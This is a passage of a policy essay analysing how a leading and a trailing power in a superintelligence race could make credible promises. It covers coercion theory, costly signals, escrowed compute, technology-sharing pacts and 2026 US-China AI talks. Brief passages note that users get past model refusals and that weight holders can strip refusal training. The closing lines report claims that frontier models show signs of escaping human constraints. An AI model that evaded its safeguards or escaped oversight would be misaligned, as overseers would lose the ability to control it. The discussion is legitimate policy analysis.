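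The models leave out other factors that affect commitments. The main calculations of Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues also treat the gap as known and end the race when one state wins, although the loser might continue and cause a disaster later. A state that can see its rival's choice before responding has options that a single simultaneous decision does not allow, including the leader's vow to match its rival.

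A smaller winner's advantage could lead both powers to pause without any threat. In the original case, without sabotage, the trailing power would choose to pause alongside the leader if the winner's advantage were below about 0.78 instead of 1. The leader might lower the advantage by sharing some of the benefits of superintelligence. *The IAEA Solution* considers a related bargain, in which the leader shares other technology with a rival that gives up the dangerous kind, and finds that the size of the gap can affect whether the bargain succeeds. In either bargain, the trailing power would have to believe that the leader will still share after it has won.

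## Why the leader finds it hard to promise restraint

The leader can promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, or just to leave the loser alone, but it would have to keep that promise after winning, when it has the least need to. The promise is hard to believe because of the same power that makes the leader's threats credible. Political scientists have studied the same difficulty in ordinary military threats.

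### Why weaker states defy stronger ones

States mostly threaten much weaker opponents, yet their threats often fail. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, traces this to the weaker state's concern for its reputation. If it gives in, the stronger state may decide that it yields easily and demand more. The weaker state may therefore resist a demand that it would accept if it knew no others would follow. The stronger state could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that powerful states tend to underestimate this concern and offer too little.

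Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and demanded that Finland move the border, give up islands in the Gulf of Finland and allow a naval base at Hanko. Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and kept asking whether the Finns would perhaps give up this island. The Finns saw that the Soviets were probing for their limit and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union attacked on November 30. Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

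The same work includes a formal model of the problem. Suppose the object in dispute is worth 1, the stronger state would win a war with probability 0.60, and war would inflict losses of 0.10 on a tough target and 0.30 on a weak one, whoever won. A weak target that expects only one demand will give up as much as 0.90, because fighting would leave it with 0.10 on average. Suppose instead that a second, similar dispute may follow, and the target weights it at 80% of the first. By resisting now, a weak target can appear tough and face a smaller demand next time, so it will concede only 0.74 in the first dispute. A stronger state that could credibly promise not to make a second demand could therefore demand 0.16 more without a fight.

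*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state threatened force to make another change the status quo. Targets complied fully in 41.4% of them, and stronger challengers did worse than weaker ones.

| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
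| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these cannot replace a fuller analysis. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that the data, taken at face value, would imply that military weakness is an advantage. Selection is a likelier explanation. A weak state will rarely threaten a stronger one unless it has a special reason to expect success, while a strong state can risk making a threat that fails. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, also argue that the debate over nuclear threats neglects strategic selection. Sechser's model also implies that stronger states make riskier demands because war would harm them less. Strong states could therefore fail often even if their targets believed every promise.

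An experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, provides more direct evidence about promises. In 2018, the researchers asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a future crisis in which China demanded American recognition of its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. They randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a record of keeping the deal made the assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

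The three researchers think Sechser's explanation is more complicated than it needs to be. They think the target resists because it expects intolerable demands even if it yields. Their version fits superintelligence better, since a reputation for toughness is of little use against a rival that no longer fears a fight. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the general problem the "assurance dilemma", according to Brown University's description of his book *The Art of Coercion*. As a state's threats to punish become more credible, its assurances that it won't punish become less credible.

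### Future power and future intentions

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it would probably win.

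The promise would come from the government, although private companies build the most capable systems. Patell and Guest think rivals may see little difference between the two. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's work, such as its Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest's "power-shift problem" is an extreme case of Fearon's point that a state may break a bargain once it is stronger. Losing $100 billion would matter to any government today, but it might seem trivial to one whose economy AI had made many times larger. Good behavior today is also weak evidence of how a state would behave once other states could no longer constrain it.

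Intentions can change too. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, where "type" is the game theorist's word for a player's hidden characteristics. New people take office, and the same people may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Cebul and his coauthors describe how the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck reassured his neighbors by taking no territory from Austria after defeating it and by making a series of treaties. His successors then undermined the policy. They also discuss Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi obtained American assurances against regime change before he dismantled his nuclear program in 2003. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened against his government.

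Patell and Guest analyze both problems with a simple game. The leader signals restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival. Only an aggressive leader would profit from domination, but the rival can't tell whether it faces an aggressive leader or a restrained one.

Suppose a preventive attack gives each side a payoff of −20, domination gives an aggressive leader 100 and its rival −80, and leaving each other alone gives both zero. The rival then does better by waiting only if the chance of domination is below 20/80, or 25%. If a restrained government had a 10% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk would pass 25% in the third year.

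### Four ways to back up a promise

A signal of restraint is credible only if it is costly, since any leader would make a costless promise to avoid being attacked. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of costly signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether its later behavior affects that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of later behavior |
|---|---|---|
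| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks the promise |
| Sunk costs | Now | None |
| Installment costs | Later | None |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps the promise |

A government can **tie its hands** by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that it would suffer a penalty for breaking its word. If the penalty in the example is 30, an aggressive leader gets 70 by dominating its rival and zero by keeping the promise, so it breaks the promise. If the penalty is 120, domination leaves it with −20, so it keeps the promise. In general, an aggressive leader keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination.

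A large enough penalty for breaking the promise works even though both kinds of leader make the promise, because the rival no longer needs to know which kind it faces. The power-shift problem is that AI might raise the gain from breaking the promise after the leader has agreed to the penalty. If the gain rises from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 120 is no longer enough to deter the leader.

A penalty that restrains an aggressive leader will also restrain one that becomes aggressive later. Patell and Guest suggest in their appendix that a change of intentions can undermine this kind of promise too, but their calculation doesn't quite fit this case. The 25% limit matters when the rival is relying on the leader's good intentions, or when a new leader values domination more than avoiding the penalty.

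It is hard to see who would impose such a large penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. They also cite a survey experiment by Takei in which audience costs made assurances credible, but they doubt that such penalties would be enough by themselves.

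Congress could further restrict the president's use of force. Presidents have sometimes ordered limited attacks without congressional approval, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits such operations to 60 days. A new law could require consultation with Congress before any use of force against another state, but its wording would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, while an attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action would also need tighter rules, since a president can sometimes tell only eight members of Congress about it.

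**Sunk costs.** The leader could spend a large sum just to show that it is sincere, but this fails. If the rival attacks any leader that doesn't pay, either kind of leader would end up with −20 by not paying.

| Sunk cost | Restrained leader's payoff if it pays | Aggressive leader's payoff if it pays | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 90 | Both |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | Only the aggressive leader |
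| 130 | −130 | −30 | Neither |

An aggressive leader would pay any sum that a restrained leader would pay. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive leader also expects to gain 100 later, so it will pay more to be left alone. Once it has the advantage, the money it spent earlier gives it no reason to hold back.

Threats work differently, because a state that cares a lot about a dispute will spend more to make its threat believable than one that is bluffing. In Sechser's data, threats succeeded 50% of the time when the challenger mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers, and 12.5% of the time when it did neither. Mobilization also prepares a state to fight, so the expense alone doesn't explain the difference.

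A leader could take on **installment costs**, which are regular future payments like those a country makes to maintain a military base that protects an ally. These have the same flaw as sunk costs, because the leader would owe the money whether or not it dominated its rival. An aggressive leader would therefore agree to the payments to get the chance to dominate.

**Reducible costs.** The leader pays a deposit in advance and gets it back by keeping its promise. If it deposits 120 and would lose the deposit by dominating its rival, even an aggressive leader does better by holding back. As with tying hands, the penalty has to match the gain from domination, but it doesn't depend on angry voters or on foreign governments that still have some leverage. Patell and Guest therefore consider reducible costs among the more promising signals. In their model, the leader also loses the deposit if its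 rival attacks anyway, so it has to be fairly confident that the rival will be reassured.

### Stronger devices

Patell and Guest describe several ways to impose these larger penalties or to make domination impossible. They stress that the most ambitious are speculative and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

#### Assets in escrow

An independent third party could hold American money or other assets and return them only if the United States kept its promise. But an aggressive leader could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. A deposit without an end date would avoid this. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States tried to dominate a rival.

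The host would need to recognize a violation reliably and act before American forces could take the chips back. The rival would also have to check how much computing power the United States had elsewhere. Even if everyone followed the rules, the arrangement could weaken over time, because the United States might build enough new chips at home to do without those abroad. The deposit could grow with the American economy, but each increase would require the consent of the United States at a time when it needed its rival's trust less.

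#### Weapons that work only in defense

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in the 1980s, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Such a weapon might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individuals from using them without authorization, but the locks don't restrain the government that owns them.

A rival would have to confirm that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, that they covered most of the American arsenal, and that the United States wasn't building replacements without them. Even with a genuine shield, the owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Patell and Guest think geographic limits would be easier to agree on, since a missile that shuts down over certain territory only has to detect its location, not determine who started a war.

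#### Automatic penalties

A system could automatically shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centers, if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, so even an automatic penalty may need other states to cooperate.

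The larger the penalty, the more the leader has to fear a false alarm, including one that an enemy creates deliberately. An emergency override would reduce that danger but could also let an aggressive leader escape the penalty. Newly trained AI systems might not be subject to the penalty. The trigger could cover attempts to build such systems, but it would then have to detect secret development as well as open attacks.

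#### AI systems built to refuse

American developers could build models that either lack the abilities needed for domination or refuse to use them for that purpose. They could start by writing respect for national sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if officials could get around it.

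Turning that signal into a guarantee would be much harder. Users often find ways to make models do what their developers have tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Special chips might enforce some limits, but they could take several years to develop. Even a model that refused to design weapons could contribute to research that the armed forces later used for weapons.

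A rival would need to verify that the leader's known models would refuse and that the leader had no secret model that would comply. Testing the known models could reveal how the leader built them, and ruling out secret ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

A model might also refuse to attack another country but help build a successor that wouldn't refuse. To prevent this, each generation would have to help with AI development only if the next generation had the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this would be technically very difficult and also risky. Developers may need to change a system's goals if it turns out to be dangerous, and a method for making goals permanent could preserve bad ones too.

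### How much reassurance a rival needs

These measures probably won't fully reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use that advantage. Patell and Guest answer that such certainty is unrealistic. The rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy another state.

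Suppose a rival puts the chance of the first at 80%, the second at 80% if the first is true, and the third at 60% if both are true. Its estimate of the chance of domination is then 38%, above the 25% limit in the earlier example. If measures lowered only the last estimate to 35%, the total would fall to 22% and the rival would no longer want a preventive war. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years may also need to trust the leader's promise only until then.

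This is a good reason not to dismiss weak signals. But the doubts that help the leader may fade as its AI improves. If the first two estimates both rose to 95%, the third would have to fall below 28%. The leader would then have to make its promise more convincing just as it became more tempted to break it.

The model also includes only one form of attack, which always succeeds. Suppose the rival could instead try covert sabotage at a cost of 5, with a 40% chance of success. It would do so whenever it put the chance of domination above 16%. If the leader held that chance to 22%, the rival would no longer have a reason to go to war, but it would still have a reason to attempt sabotage.

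Patell and Guest note that if the United States could make binding promises, rivals might pressure it to make unreasonable ones. A leader that can't bind itself has less to fear from such pressure, but it also can't make binding promises that would benefit both sides.

### Relying less on trust

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would show restraint in using new capabilities. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. His plan therefore adds better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all the ability to withstand attacks.

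He argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War. In his account, nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on a constant threat to attack first. He wants both powers to be confident that they could survive a surprise and respond to it.

The plan depends heavily on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. If he is right, the leader never has to promise restraint while holding overwhelming power, because it never gains such power all at once. Mazarr wrote in February 2026, before METR's finding about the acceleration at Anthropic. That finding makes a slow transition somewhat less safe to assume.

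His advice to keep up is also easier for the United States to follow than for China. An American government can reassure itself by protecting its lead, but China would have to close the gap, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

The Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose requires even less trust, because the United States can make its AI industry more resilient and strengthen its defenses without persuading China of anything. These measures reduce the harm China could do out of fear, but they don't reassure China, which might even worry more if its own threats stopped working.

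A trailing power could follow a similar strategy. That would make Patell and Guest's penalty easier to set, because the leader would gain less by attacking a rival that could survive whatever an American superintelligence might do.

### The trailing power's matching promise

A trailing power that threatens sabotage also faces Pauly's assurance dilemma, because it has to promise not to sabotage a leader that complies. Better access to American infrastructure makes China's threat more believable but its promise to hold back less believable. In discussing automatic penalties, Patell and Guest suggest that hackers like Volt Typhoon, which American agencies linked to the Chinese state in 2024, may already be able to cut the power to important military data centers. That access would work equally well against an American government that had kept its side of a bargain.

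The power-shift problem is much less severe for the trailing power. Sabotage might delay the leader by some months, but it wouldn't make the saboteur dominant, and the leader could still retaliate. Suppose the trailing power would gain 15 from sabotaging a compliant leader and lose 40 from retaliation. It would keep its promise as long as the leader had more than a 37.5% chance of identifying it as the saboteur. By contrast, an aggressive leader in the earlier example faced a temptation of 100, and there might be nobody left to punish it.

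But the leader may not be able to identify a saboteur, so the trailing power could break its promise without being caught, or keep it and still be blamed for an ordinary equipment failure. The trailing power's intentions could also change. A government that found American superiority bearable one year might become desperate the next, even if the leader had complied throughout.

China could make its promise more convincing by revealing some of its access to American networks and letting American engineers remove it. But that would weaken the threat that had persuaded the United States to comply, and American officials still wouldn't know how much access remained.

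## What kinds of agreement unequal powers can enforce

An agreement between states lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it, so even a trailing power that gives up its access to American networks needs to keep some threat it would carry out.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from 2022, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager suggest that the threat to resume racing could be enough to enforce an agreement. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. In an equivalent AI bargain, the leader would share some of its technology and the trailing power would give up the most dangerous line of work.

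### Trading technology for restraint

In the model, two states build up their knowledge of basic AI. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery that advances the frontier could be transformative AI, which would end the race and bring lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

Under the pact, the trailing power stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the trailing power an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader is sure to win as long as the pact holds, while its rival gets a growing stock of tested technology for free. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

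One of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases shows why the states keep the pact. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state once both have it. Doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period, and the risk of accidents lowers each state's payoff by another 0.25. Winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it lowers the payoff by 4.

A leader that keeps one discovery to itself gains about 0.45 per period. Its rival then resumes research, which raises the leader's expected losses from accidents by 0.25. The leader shares only if its fear of losing the race adds at least about 0.20 to those losses, and this fear shrinks as its lead grows. The trailing power saves 1.25 per period by staying out of the race but gives up its chance of winning, which is worth more when it is close behind.

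| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Trailing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Pact |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to stop | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The effect depends on high stakes. If losing the race reduces a power's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the trailing power will stop at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never shares.

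The effect also disappears if basic AI is less valuable. A trailing power that is far enough behind may then drop out without a deal, or the leader may keep sharing just to avoid the accidents its rival would cause. If basic AI is very valuable, both sides race regardless of the gap between them.

The model measures the gap in discoveries, which can't be converted into months, so it can't show whether the United States and China are in the middle range. But it suggests that the chance for a deal can pass. If American chip controls widen the gap, Washington may lose interest in sharing, and if China gets very close, Beijing may lose interest in stopping.

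The pact ends with an American victory, which is a serious weakness from China's point of view. China's threat to resume racing protects its supply of older technology until then but is worthless afterward. Stafford and Trager mention sabotage and war only as possible extensions. A trailing power that expected defeat to be ruinous might prefer either one to a steady supply of its rival's older technology.

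### Why cash payments can fail

The leader could pay its rival not to do research. A single large payment doesn't work, because the trailing power can take the money and continue its research. With regular payments, the leader continues to advance while its rival stands still, so the gap grows and the leader has less and less reason to pay.

Suppose a leader pays its rival not to race, and could stop paying once it is five discoveries ahead because the rival would no longer find racing worthwhile. When the lead reaches four, the trailing power knows the payments will soon end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four. That gives the trailing power a reason to start racing at three, and the same reasoning continues until neither side accepts the deal in the first place.

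Sharing technology avoids this problem because the gap doesn't grow. The leader knows that the trailing power is as able to return to the race in the tenth year as in the first.

Stafford and Trager find that when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, sharing works and payments do not. In other cases, both kinds of deal work, or only payments do. Payments also have an advantage if something unexpected tempts the trailing power to return to the race, because by then it may be too far behind to do so.

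The leader could instead let its rival use American models without explaining how they work. That would probably have the same weakness as cash, since the leader could cut off access later and the rival would have learned little about building its own models.

China already gets some American technology through distillation, without promising anything in return. If the United States manages to block distillation, it will have more to offer in a bargain.

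### What happens if one side can hide its work

Stafford and Trager test the pact under two kinds of secrecy. In one version, the trailing power can do research secretly while still receiving the leader's technology. It can't use its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is a long way off or if accidents are likely or damaging. Otherwise it can be, and a leader that expects its rival to cheat won't share its technology.

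In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the trailing power can't insist on getting something each time the leader makes one. Instead, the leader has to hand over a discovery at fixed intervals. This pact can work, but it may collapse even if nobody cheats.

For example, suppose a leader that is two discoveries ahead has a 25% chance of making another each month and owes its rival one every four months. It has a 3% chance of discovering nothing in the first year. It would then have nothing to hand over at the third deadline, and its rival couldn't tell whether it was unlucky or dishonest.

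In each version, only one side can hide its work, whereas American and Chinese developers can both keep secrets. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would probably be visible in hiring and purchases. They also think a little cheating could help, because a trailing power would be more willing to sign if it could do some research without being caught. The argument about hiring is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research, because a secret project might need few new employees. It would still need a lot of computing power.

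### How good is the comparison with nuclear weapons?

Stafford and Trager's main historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow rapidly within a decade. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to other countries. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into two classes. Several were close to being able to build a bomb, so the superpowers had to take the objection seriously. The final treaty of 1968 included a duty to share civilian nuclear technology. This resembles the middle range in the model, since the countries without the bomb were close enough to be a threat but far enough behind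 to value the help.

The scholar Dane Swango disputes this interpretation, arguing that the United States was not committed to helping countries just because they renounced nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. But he also reports that allies and nonaligned states said they could not accept such an unequal system without something in exchange. The countries American officials needed to persuade apparently thought of the treaty as a trade, even if the officials did not.

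It is harder to show that the trade reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Several studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue the bomb. One, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons program, but that may be because countries that didn't want the bomb were more willing to join. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether a regime based on sharing has done more harm than good.

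Even if the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, China would be in a very different position from most of its members if it gave up advanced AI. Many of them could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but China would have no equivalent ally. The treaty also did the least to restrain the countries that most wanted the bomb. China joined only in 1992, when it was already a recognized nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

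Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a model that is good at commercial programming may also be good at AI research. The nuclear powers already had the bomb when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to disarm but set no deadline, and more than half a century later they still have their arsenals. A trailing power in AI could reasonably expect a leader's promises to go unfulfilled too.

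An agreement to share only safety technology would be much easier to enforce. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. A leader that helps its rival prevent accidents benefits directly, so it doesn't need a promise in return. The difficulty in AI is that a method for controlling a model can also make the model more useful.

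### Stopping first from behind

A trailing power that is going to lose anyway might gain by stopping, even if the leader gives it nothing in return, because it would be better off losing to a careful winner. If it stops and proves it, the leader has one less reason to hurry and can use some of its lead to work on safety.

Suppose the United States is in the lead and certain to win, and China would lose 30 from a safe American victory. If both sides race, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. If China stops and the United States slows down, that risk falls to 5%, and China's expected loss falls from 44 to 33.5.

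China's decision depends on several conditions:

- **It must have little chance of winning.** If winning safely would be worth 50 to China, it should stop only if its chance of being first is below about 16%.
- **Defeat must be better than catastrophe.** If an American victory would also cost China 100, stopping gains it nothing.
- **The United States has to use the time well.** If China has a 5% chance of winning, it should stop only if it thinks the United States is more than 30% likely to slow down in response.

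The United States would also benefit from slowing down, provided it trusts China to keep to the pause. If winning safely is worth 50 to it as well, slowing down raises its expected payoff from 20 to 42.5. But if China secretly resumes and wins, the United States gets −44, so it should slow down only if it thinks the chance of this is below 26%.

Other models of races offer some support for the idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which competitors who learn they are far behind give up the prize, which makes the race less risky. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a leader that is far ahead pauses anyway, so the trailing power only loses by stopping.

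American companies hurry partly because of China, but also because they compete with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all close to the frontier and would still be competing after a Chinese pause. A few extra months might also do little for safety if the problem is very hard. And if progress comes in sudden jumps, neither side can be confident that the trailing power has already lost or that the leader has months to spare.

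China could prove most convincingly that it had paused by destroying or handing over the chips needed for advanced AI, but it could then no longer threaten to resume racing if the United States broke its side of a bargain. Sealing the chips under the watch of foreign inspectors would be a better compromise. The United States would know within days if China broke the seals, and China could still return to the race. This would reassure the United States less than destroying the chips, but it would give the United States a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

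### Equal limits, a frozen gap or a chance to catch up

Any agreement on limits has to settle what happens to the gap between the leader and its rival. Suppose the leader has 90 units of computing power and the rival has 10, which matches Parrack's estimate that the United States has about nine times as much as China. Several limits that sound fair have very different effects on that gap.

| Limit | Leader | Trailing power | Who would object |
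|---|---|---|---|
| Each side stays at its present level | 90 | 10 | Trailing power |
| Each side cuts by half | 45 | 5 | Trailing power |
| Neither side may exceed 90 | 90 | Up to 90 | Leader |
| Neither side may exceed 10 | 10 | 10 | Leader |

The first two limits preserve the leader's ninefold advantage. A ceiling of 90 lets the trailing power catch up, while a ceiling of 10 makes the two equal immediately. Both ceilings are the same for each side, but only the leader has to give something up. A ceiling far above 90 would be easier for both to accept because it wouldn't restrict either of them yet.

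Equal limits are more natural when the two sides are already nearly equal. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union about 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. Both had far more than that, so neither had to accept a smaller arsenal than the other's.

A trailing power may still accept a frozen gap if it expects the gap to widen without a deal. Japan did so in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited its battleship tonnage to 60% of the American and British levels. Japan had publicly demanded 70%, but the demand was not credible because American codebreakers had read the instructions telling its negotiators to settle for 60%. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build up their fortifications on certain Pacific islands. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

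China might see a freeze in AI in the same way. If it expected American chip controls and AI-assisted research to leave it much further behind by 2028, it could be better off keeping the present gap. But an American government with the same expectations would have less reason to offer a freeze. The deal is most likely if China is more pessimistic than the United States about China's prospects, or if both are very worried about a catastrophe.

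The trailing power would prefer a limit that lets it catch up. The leader might accept one if it feared a catastrophe more than it valued its lead and trusted its rival to stop at parity, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Such a limit might also improve safety, since Stafford and colleagues find that a capable trailing power with a bitter rival may take fewer risks after catching up. The deal would be hardest to enforce while the trailing power was catching up, because the leader would be giving up its advantage before it could see whether the other would stop. Once they were equal, either could respond to a violation by racing, with a similar chance of winning.

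An agreement that freezes the gap has the opposite problem. The leader could break out faster than its rival because it would have more chips, and probably more factories to make them. The trailing power would therefore need another way to punish violations, such as restricting mineral exports.

Limits on how states use AI are easier to agree on because they don't change the gap between the leading and trailing powers. Neither side has to give up computing power to promise, for example, that AI will not launch an attack by itself. Most of the progress between Washington and Beijing in 2026 involved either limits of this kind or communication.

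### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. At their September meeting in Washington, they created a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a second channel, for reporting AI incidents to each other. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

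A channel for communicating about incidents could prevent a dangerous mistake, such as one government taking an ordinary failure for sabotage. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public information in mid-November on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without such rules, it is hard for either government to accuse the other of a violation.

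The September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important because working groups could keep problems from escalating.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange is close to the sharing of safety technology that Ding describes, and it doesn't require either side to slow down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

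Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides kept this promise, it would rule out fully automated retaliation, one way a trailing power could make its threats more credible. But neither side can easily inspect the other's military software to check that it has kept the promise.

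China's official account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention a joint pledge on military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account confirms it. A promise that the two governments describe differently is a weak commitment, because each can later deny having broken it.

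None of these outcomes limits how capable a model may be or penalizes breaking a promise. The incident channel and the dialogue work only as long as both sides find them useful.

### Threats and offers outside the AI talks

The two governments have used threats and offers mainly over trade and chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new limits would test the improvement in relations. Washington could have offered to postpone the restrictions in return for some Chinese restraint in AI, but no such deal is among the reported outcomes.

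The United States lets China buy one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under license. This could in principle be the leader's half of Stafford and Trager's bargain. But Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own chips, and the United States can't get much restraint in exchange for something China doesn't much want. CNAS recommends ensuring that American technology does not help Chinese AI development, which would rule out the bargain altogether.

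China can still threaten to restrict its mineral exports. The two countries were still discussing American concerns about rare earth supplies in September, and they extended their trade truce by two months. The remaining tariff questions will probably go to a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. This is China's strongest peaceful threat, and so far it has helped China bargain over trade, but there is no sign that China has tried to exchange minerals for limits on American AI.

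China has also asked other countries to share technology. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as part of a plan that included technology sharing, according to NIPP, an American think tank. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that Trump administration officials want other countries to have access to American AI to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. This sharing is a way to compete with China, whereas Stafford and Trager's bargain would offer China technology.

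Chinese concern about the danger may be growing. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If Chinese leaders believe this, they should be more willing to accept limits, even ones that leave China behind. But an essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and a trailing power would have reason to publish such a warning just to encourage the leading power to slow down.

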